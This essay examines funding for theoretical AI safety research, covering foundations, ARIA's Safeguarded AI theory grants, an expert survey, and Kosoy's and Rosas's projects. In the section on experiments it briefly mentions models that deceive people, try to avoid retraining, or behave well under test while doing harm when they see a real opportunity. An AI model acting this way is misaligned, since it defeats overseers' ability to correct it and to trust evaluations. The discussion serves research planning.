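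The dataset has few events in agent foundations after 2021. The last is from 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the field, decided to move from technical research to communications and policy. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes the decline to donors, who no longer found abstract theories of agency convincing once large neural networks dominated AI. That is plausible, but some researchers may have changed their minds for the same reason, and a list of events can't distinguish their influence from that of donors.

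The dataset is less reliable on who now funds the field. It shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, but it counts only itemised grants, which total about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026. According to public figures, Coefficient Giving alone gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, in 226 grants.

Philanthropy has grown even faster since. Coefficient Giving may give about $1 billion for AI safety in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and could reach $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give $250 million. These totals are rough and do not list theory separately. But the ceiling for both phases of ARIA's theory strand was about $7 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, so lack of money no longer stops a foundation from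 funding theory on ARIA's scale.

### Who kept paying for theory

Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year with money from Coefficient Giving, sorted theoretical work in 2025 into nine agendas. Its staffing estimates for eight of them total between 14 and 73 full-time researchers, and it had no estimate for the ninth, agent foundations. It listed 65 papers across all nine agendas, compared with 44 papers and an estimated 50 to 100 researchers for sparse coding, a single interpretability method. These figures are rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each agenda, but the difference in scale is large enough to hold even if they are considerably off.

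The learning-theoretic agenda had three researchers. Its listed funders included SFF, ARIA, AISI and Coefficient Giving, so Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation, had not abandoned theory altogether. SFF, EA Funds and Manifund, a platform where individual donors choose projects, supported research on how structures form in neural networks during training. Funders of theory about groups of AI systems included SFF, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures. The lists don't give amounts, and a funder could be listed for a small grant made several years ago.

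The smaller foundations reduce the risk that good work goes unfunded because one organisation overlooks it. SFF made 89 grants in 2025, worth about $35 million in total. Schmidt Sciences, which mainly supports academics, made 27 AI safety grants worth about $10 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, which suits a mathematician working alone, but it is reorganising and may pay late. An agenda with three researchers could lose one of them if funding is delayed by a few months.

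### The case for experiments

Open Philanthropy thought researchers should answer questions about today's AI models by experiment wherever they could. Researchers can learn from an experiment within weeks that an idea fails, but they can find a definition of agency convincing for years because nothing tests it. Early theorists had little choice but to work without experiments, since the systems that worried them did not exist. Researchers can now study models that deceive people or try to avoid retraining. Understanding agency had also proved extremely difficult, and the work had rarely connected with real AI systems, as even people sympathetic to the field might concede.

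Open Philanthropy itself also presented much of the opposing case. Many current safety methods work only while an AI system cannot outwit the people supervising it. A system that can tell a test from a real opportunity to do harm could behave well in every experiment. Experiments also cannot cover every input, which was Dalrymple's objection to testing.

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of tested theories, not just trial and error. ARIA had made a similar comparison when it launched Safeguarded AI. Open Philanthropy added that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful. That is a reason to fund it early, because theorists may not have enough time if funders wait until experiments stop working.

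Open Philanthropy and researchers in agent foundations disagree mostly about which theory to fund. Open Philanthropy wanted theory that makes predictions about neural networks, while the researchers want results that would hold whatever an AI system is made of, including proofs that some designs cannot be safe. A theorem about today's training methods may no longer apply if the next generation of AI works differently. A theorem about agents in general would still apply, but only to systems that meet its assumptions. For example, it might assume that an agent's preferences are consistent, but a real AI system might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

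*Agent foundations* defends the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Scientists test theories against observations, while mathematicians can study axioms that describe nothing real. The field's ideas are supposed to describe real agents, but the most important of those agents do not exist yet. This helps to explain why the usual tests of a good proposal work badly, but it doesn't give funders another test. A foundation that wants to support the field therefore has to rely heavily on its judgement of the people involved.

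Open Philanthropy's preference for experiments makes sense for questions that researchers can test on current models. It is a weaker reason to set a high bar for funding other research, particularly for a funder that thinks its favoured methods may fail on more capable AI. Hiring people who can assess agent foundations research would partly solve the problem, although they might be just as sceptical.

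### How experts ranked theory

One foundation's preferences could be unusual, so it helps to compare them with those of a wider group. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part, each rating only the areas they knew.

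The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

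| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical foundations for evaluation | 24 | 4.07 | 3.81 | 15–16 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
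| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 75 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 |

Practical evaluation and monitoring took most of the top places, which broadly supports Open Philanthropy's choices. Within theory, though, the experts reversed the funder's order, ranking decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) above the theory of deep learning. Open Philanthropy had marked agency with a dagger, but not the theory of what networks learn. However, only three people rated each deep-learning topic, so a single sceptic could have lowered its rating substantially.

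Formal verification ranked low mainly because of its tractability score. Its importance score was close to the 4.00 for controlling untrusted models, which ranked 15th. With that area's tractability score of 4.25, formal verification would have ranked 19th. Experts might now rate its tractability higher, because AI has since made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. Their original scores were for verifying AI systems, though, which remains far harder.

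O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their survey disadvantages research that needs more time, because it asks about $10 million over two years. The question fits ARIA's theory strand well, since the strand's funding ceilings came to about $7 million for roughly two years of work. A score of 3 meant "neutral", so on average the experts neither expected measurable progress on formal verification from a programme of that size nor ruled it out.

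The experts disagreed most about verifiable and robust architectures, a topic closely related to ARIA's approach. Their importance scores had a variance of 2.63, more than three-quarters of the maximum possible for their average score, which would occur only if every expert answered either 1 or 5. An ARIA director who agreed with the experts who scored such a topic highly could fund it despite the disagreement.

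The survey cannot show whether the enthusiasts are right. People who work on formal verification are more likely than most to give it a rating, and probably more likely to think it promising. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

### Whether foundations had funded formal methods

Neither of Open Philanthropy's two calls included formal verification as a research area. The closest topic in 2025 was a small part of the work on toy models. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test whether understanding a network in more detail allows shorter proofs about its behaviour. This resembles the proof about file compression, where knowing how the program worked made it unnecessary to check every possible file.

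Foundations did fund some formal methods work outside these calls. Coefficient Giving supported Theorem, a research nonprofit that became a start-up, to develop verification for AI-written code. Theorem later worked with Anthropic on the 123 open-source libraries. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was also saying that better AI had created an opportunity to expand formal verification. Arb Research lists it as a funder of guaranteed safe AI, along with SFF, Manifund and ARIA.

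Judging by these grants, foundations seem to have been moving towards formal methods at about the same time as ARIA, and there is no sign that they had cut an earlier, larger programme. The claim that philanthropy narrowed the field therefore fits agent foundations much better than formal verification or category theory, where foundations had little support to withdraw.

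## Whether public money reopened room for theory

Private foundations were most reluctant to pay for agent foundations. ARIA's money could have made up for this by supporting researchers whom those foundations had turned away, by funding work on the same questions regardless of who did it, or by making it easier to earn a living from AI safety theory of any kind.

### Who received the money

Twenty-five people lead the 22 theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*. Sixteen of the projects have leaders at universities, mostly computer scientists and mathematicians. Independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, lead two others. The leaders of the remaining four are at small organisations: Vanessa Kosoy at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit; David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK; Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification; and Stefano Gogioso at the company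 Hashberg.

Only Kosoy has a clear record of earlier grants from AI safety funders for the same research. Myers has an indirect link to such funders through the Topos Institute, the American counterpart of Topos Research UK. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) lists a $69,000 grant to the institute from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in January 2023. Fernando Rosas belongs to PIBBSS, a donor-funded nonprofit that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety.

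| Link to AI safety foundations | Projects |
|---|---|
| Earlier grants for the same line of research | 1 (Kosoy) |
| An earlier grant to a related organisation | 1 (Myers) |
| Membership of a donor-supported network, but no earlier personal grant found | 1 (Rosas) |
| None found | 19 |

The figure of 19 is probably a little too high. Foundations often pay a university or a sponsoring charity without naming the researcher, and neither they nor ARIA publish the funding histories of ARIA's theorists. Some of the 19 were also already familiar with the field. Arb Research, for example, names Alessandro Abate of Oxford among the people working on guaranteed safe AI. But even if the count misses several earlier grants, most of ARIA's theorists had not previously received money from safety foundations.

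John Wentworth, David Lorell, Sam Eisenstat and the Agent Foundations Field Network, who would most obviously have benefited from a public rescue, do not lead ARIA theory projects either. SFF supported all four in 2025. Kosoy is therefore the only example supporting the claim that public money went back to the same people, and Kosoy had not lost private support.

### Kosoy's question

Learning theorists often assume that the learner starts with a list of possible worlds, one of which describes the real world exactly. This assumption is reasonable for a card game, but in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that an exact description of the physical world would be astronomically large, and that no agent inside the world has enough computing power to work with it.

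The assumption can fail even in a tiny world if someone else in it is also learning. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock, paper, scissors many times, and each assumes that the other always makes the same move. Each should then watch for that move and play whatever beats it. But doing so means changing moves in response to the opponent, which the opponent had ruled out. They could add "watches and responds" to the list of possible opponents, but the best strategy against the longer list may be a cleverer one that is not on it either.

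Theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) connect it to AI alignment in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. An AI system has to learn about its users and other AI systems, some of which may be more capable or run nearly the same code.

Kosoy's remedy uses sets of probabilities, like those for Ellsberg's urn, so that each hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements fairly well, but people's behaviour is harder to predict and may depend on how the robot has treated them.

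Suppose a hospital robot delivers one tray per trip, either by lift or along a corridor. A tray sent by lift arrives on time with probability 0.8. In the corridor, the probability can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95, depending on whether people step aside, and it can change from one trip to the next. The highest probability the robot can guarantee is therefore 0.8, by taking the lift. Its regret after T trips is 0.8 × T minus the expected number of trays that arrived on time. The robot starts without these figures, and a regret bound is an upper limit on its regret while it learns them.

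The robot has to learn only enough to do at least as well as the guarantee, which makes the method usable in a world too complicated to describe. If people always step aside, for example, the robot may never discover that the corridor can be as bad as 0.6, but it loses nothing by using the corridor.

### What the project produced

Appel and Kosoy worked out a general theory of when a learner can keep such regret low. One case they studied is a world with a limited number of states, where an opponent can influence what happens next. Earlier researchers had shown that regret over T rounds need grow no faster than T to the power 2/3. Appel and Kosoy lowered this limit to the square root of T, which over a million rounds is a drop from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constant factors. But their method may take far too long to run.

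Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied a simpler problem without probabilities. For example, a learner watches a car and predicts the set of places where it could be a moment later. The laws of physics limit where the car can go, and the driver chooses among those places. A prediction is correct if it includes the place where the car actually goes and no place that the laws of physics rule out, so the learner can't succeed by answering "anywhere". Kosoy proved that there are only three kinds of problem, which differ in how many mistakes the best learner makes. In the easiest kind, the number of mistakes is fixed, however many predictions the learner makes. In the middle kind, it grows with the square root of the number of predictions, ignoring some smaller factors, so 10,000 predictions lead to on the order of 100 mistakes. In the hardest kind, it grows in proportion to the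 number of predictions.

Kosoy and Pathak returned to the running time. Their learner keeps a region of results it treats as possible and picks the option whose worst result within that region is best. It repeats that option and tracks the average result. If the average strays far enough outside the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement is substantial, so few are needed. The method runs in a reasonable time, and regret grows with roughly the square root of T.

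The method works when the possible choices and results each fill a ball and linear equations connect them. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that there is little room to extend it, because the problem becomes NP-hard if the results instead fill a shape with flat sides and corners. No fast general method then exists unless many other problems that seem intractable are also easy.

These papers contain what Kosoy's ARIA project set out to find, regret bounds for learners with only a partial description of the world, but they are still a long way from a result about aligned AI. Kosoy eventually wants to prove that a particular method of alignment works under clearly stated assumptions, but Kosoy and Pathak call their paper only "a small step in that direction". Will Petillo, who interviewed Kosoy, gives a good reason for starting with fundamentals: people can argue indefinitely about whether an AI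 system has "goals" if nobody has defined the word.

### Who paid Kosoy before and after ARIA

Kosoy's research had private money before ARIA funded it. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists $423,000 for ALTER from SFF and more than $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Those sums may also have paid for ALTER's other work, but another $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants went specifically to the learning-theoretic agenda. ALTER also received $320,000 from the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but returned most of it.

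Kosoy's undated appeal for donations, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, reports spending of about $400,000 over the past year. The money came from ARIA, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one, drawn at random, decides where it goes. ARIA has not published the size of Kosoy's grant. If it was close to £134,000, the estimated average for the theory projects other than Sam Staton's, it would have covered roughly two-fifths of that spending, which is close to the cost of one of the group's two researchers.

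The appeal for a third researcher raised nothing, but other funders kept paying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes $140,000 for CORAL, the laboratory where Kosoy and Appel now work, including $50,000 already advanced. Kosoy and Pathak thank ARIA and Coefficient Giving for supporting their October 2026 paper. Coefficient Giving, which had set a high bar for research on agency, probably began to support this work after ARIA did, since it appears neither in Kosoy's list of the year's funders nor in the acknowledgements of the 2025 paper with Appel.

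By September 2026 ARIA had marked Kosoy's project and six others as "closed". This most likely means that the contract had ended rather than been cancelled, since in June 2026 ARIA openly described the machine-learning strand as "cancelled as part of a strategic pivot". The other six closed projects include work on category theory, concurrency and neural network verification, so ARIA does not seem to have singled out Kosoy's project, the closest to agent foundations.

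ARIA's money also appears to have lasted beyond the first phase, which ended in September 2025. Kosoy and Pathak's paper grew out of a few months of work with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6, both from 2026, so either ARIA extended the grant or the group was still spending the original one. But ARIA has not explained why it closed seven projects and kept 15 active. A regret bound is of little direct use to someone building a store for proofs, and ARIA could have declined to renew Kosoy's project because the results did not fit the common language it wanted.

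### Rosas and the choice of a world model

Rosas moved from communications networks to complexity science and computational neuroscience, and then to working entirely on AI safety, according to *Fernando Rosas*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His ARIA project is about how to build efficient world models for testing AI agents before release.

*AI in a vat* (2025), which Rosas co-wrote, approaches the design of simulations for testing AI agents by starting from what the agent can observe, rather than from the assumption that the most detailed simulation a computer can handle is always best. Many different simulations may look identical to the agent, so the paper proposes that designers consider all of them together, work out their properties, and choose the one that suits their purpose. The mathematics comes from computational mechanics, a branch of complexity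 science that studies how different hidden processes can produce the same observations.

Suppose testers want to know how an AI agent would manage the electricity supply for 1,000 houses. Each house has its heating on or off, and all of them switch independently with the same probabilities. A simulation that tracks every house has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. If the agent sees only total demand and controls only total supply, the testers can use a simulation that tracks only how many houses have their heating on, which has 1,001 possible states. The agent can't tell the two simulations apart, so it will behave the same way in both.

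The simulation can't be made smaller in this way if the agent can cut off particular houses, because the effect of cutting off a house then depends on whether its heating is on. The smaller simulation may also be detailed enough to fool the agent but not to check the specification. If one resident depends on electrical medical equipment, for example, testers who track only totals will not see whether that resident loses power, even though the agent's behaviour is perfectly realistic.

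Designers could also pick a simulation for studying what an agent learns and how it represents this internally. This brings Rosas's work close to agent foundations, and Arb Research lists him beside Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat under the theory of concepts, the study of how different minds come to divide up the world in similar ways. His ARIA project has a more practical aim, so it is fair to count it as partly agent foundations and Kosoy's as clearly so. None of the other 20 projects appears to study what goals or agency are, although several may produce mathematics that a theorist of agency could use. For instance, Staton's programming language handles sets of probabilities much like Kosoy's, but its purpose is to let engineers write down models that they can check.

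### New groups

ARIA's most deliberate attempt to create an institution failed. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* invited people to develop a new organisation for the machine-learning strand, which the agency later cancelled.

Two of the small groups in the theory strand could owe their existence to ARIA, but the public record does not show whether they do. Topos Research UK gave an existing American institute a British counterpart, and ARIA still lists its project as active. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification is the more likely of the two to have formed around an ARIA grant, because its name closely matches the programme's purpose. ARIA has closed the lab's project, and the lab does not appear on SFF's published list for 2025. ARIA's project list does not give either group's founding date, staff numbers or other income, so it does not show whether ARIA founded them, helped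 them grow, or paid for work they would have done anyway.

CORAL is better documented. Kosoy's research was previously a sponsored project, with David Manheim running operations and Alex Appel and Gergely Szucs as employees, according to *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*. By June 2025, Kosoy and Appel were publishing as members of their own laboratory, CORAL. ARIA was paying them around that time, but so were several private funders. The new laboratory was smaller than its name suggests and grew out of a group that private donors had already established.

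### What would have happened without ARIA

Without ARIA's money, the university theorists would probably have continued with similar mathematics, since some of it, such as Mirco Giacobbe's work on circuits, was already under way. But they might not have applied it to AI safety. The best evidence would be what applicants told ARIA they would do without the funding, but ARIA has not published their answers.

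Six of the 22 project titles mention safe AI, AI safety or safeguarded AI, and two more mention world models. Most of the others, such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", could have been titles for ordinary mathematics grants. Applicants can easily add "safe AI" to a title, so even the six may reflect only a change in wording. Judging by these titles, ARIA seems mostly to have found people whose existing research suited its plan, rather than persuading many of them to change direction.

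Rosas may be an exception, since he moved into AI safety from another field and *AI in a vat* takes its scenario from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. But PIBBSS encourages such moves and might have drawn him in without ARIA. ARIA notes that Nora Ammann co-founded and led PIBBSS before joining the programme. Her link to PIBBSS may have helped ARIA find a researcher whom a conventional funder would have overlooked, but it also makes his grant weak evidence that a public agency discovered AI safety theory independently of the private network.

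Kosoy evidently did not change the research question to fit ARIA's call for proposals. The 2025 and 2026 papers continue work on sets of probabilities that private funders had already supported, and Kosoy and Pathak's introduction is about alignment and other agents, not gatekeepers. ARIA had suggested such sets as a theme, which helped. Without ARIA's funding, Kosoy would probably have continued with a smaller budget and perhaps one fewer colleague.

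Foundations do not seem to have withdrawn when ARIA arrived. SFF's support for the Topos Institute rose from $69,000 in 2023 to $220,000 in 2025, and it recommended $1.01 million for PIBBSS, although $994,000 of that depended on PIBBSS raising money from other donors. It is harder to show that foundations followed ARIA's lead. SFF's 2025 round was far larger than the $10–20 million it had expected to spend, so many groups may have received more for reasons unrelated to ARIA. The best candidate is Coefficient Giving's support for Kosoy, but the only evidence of ARIA's influence is that this support came later.

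Agent foundations itself still received more private than public money. In 2025, SFF recommended a total of about $1.5 million for Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat, the Agent Foundations Field Network and CORAL. If Kosoy and Rosas each received an average ARIA grant, the agency spent around $340,000 in total on the two projects closest to the field.

### Whether the support will last

The second phase of the theory strand was due to end in September 2026, so some of the 15 projects that ARIA then listed as active may have little time left. The programme runs only until late 2027, and ARIA has put its newest funding into cybersecurity.

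A professor whose ARIA contract ends usually still has a salary, though perhaps not the money for an assistant, while an independent researcher or a small laboratory may have to stop work. Three of the six projects outside universities have already closed, compared with four of the 16 inside them. These numbers are too small to show that ARIA treated the two groups differently, but the closures probably did more damage outside the universities.

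AISI's Alignment Project offered another public route, but it suits some theorists better than others. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is about how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. Kosoy's results on learning are relevant to that, but a category theorist who combines models of pumps and warehouses would have to propose something quite different. A researcher whose ARIA grant ended in 2026 could not move straight to AISI funding, because the institute did not expect to hold another round that year.

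Private support can depend on very few people. SFF divides its evaluators into tracks, and three evaluators in one track accounted for $211,000 of the $220,000 for the Topos Institute and nearly all of the money for PIBBSS. If one or two of them changed their minds, the next grant could be far smaller. CORAL's $140,000 had broader backing, with contributions from two tracks and from the average of all the evaluators.

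AI may make theoretical research cheaper to continue. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of their results themselves, including a version of the main bound in which regret grows with T to the power 2/3. GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve the bound to the square root of T. If this becomes normal, a small group will be able to prove much more than it could in 2024, and its main expense will be paying people to decide which theorems are worth proving. Funders may still find that work hard to judge.

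### Restored support or new support

The argument that ARIA restored lost support is strongest in Kosoy's case. ARIA, a public agency, paid for mathematics about agents in general, which the largest foundation had advised applicants to avoid if they had a choice. ARIA did not require experiments, and the same foundation now pays for that research. ARIA also made 22 theory awards, more than the 10 to 16 it had announced, and then helped to finance AISI's much larger scheme. A young mathematician who wanted to work on AI safety had more places to apply in 2025 than in 2023.

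This account doesn't explain well why so few of the grants went to agent foundations. If ARIA had meant to fund work that philanthropy had neglected, it would have been odd to choose eight projects in category theory and only one or two on agency. The account also fits Kosoy's case poorly, because private donors funded the work before ARIA did and continued to do so during its grant.

ARIA is better described as having built support for a different kind of theory. Dalrymple needed a language for world models and certificates, so he funded people who knew how to design one, most of whom had never depended on safety foundations for money. This explains the programme's many university computer scientists, its emphasis on category theory and its later turn to software. It also explains why private agent-foundations funding and ARIA's programme grew largely independently of each other.

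It explains Kosoy's grant less well. Sets of probabilities were useful for ARIA's language, but Staton and others could have supplied them without anyone studying how an agent learns about opponents as clever as itself. Most likely, Dalrymple, who knew the alignment field well and had wide discretion, thought the question was worth a small part of the budget. A director with different interests might have funded the other 21 projects but not Kosoy's.
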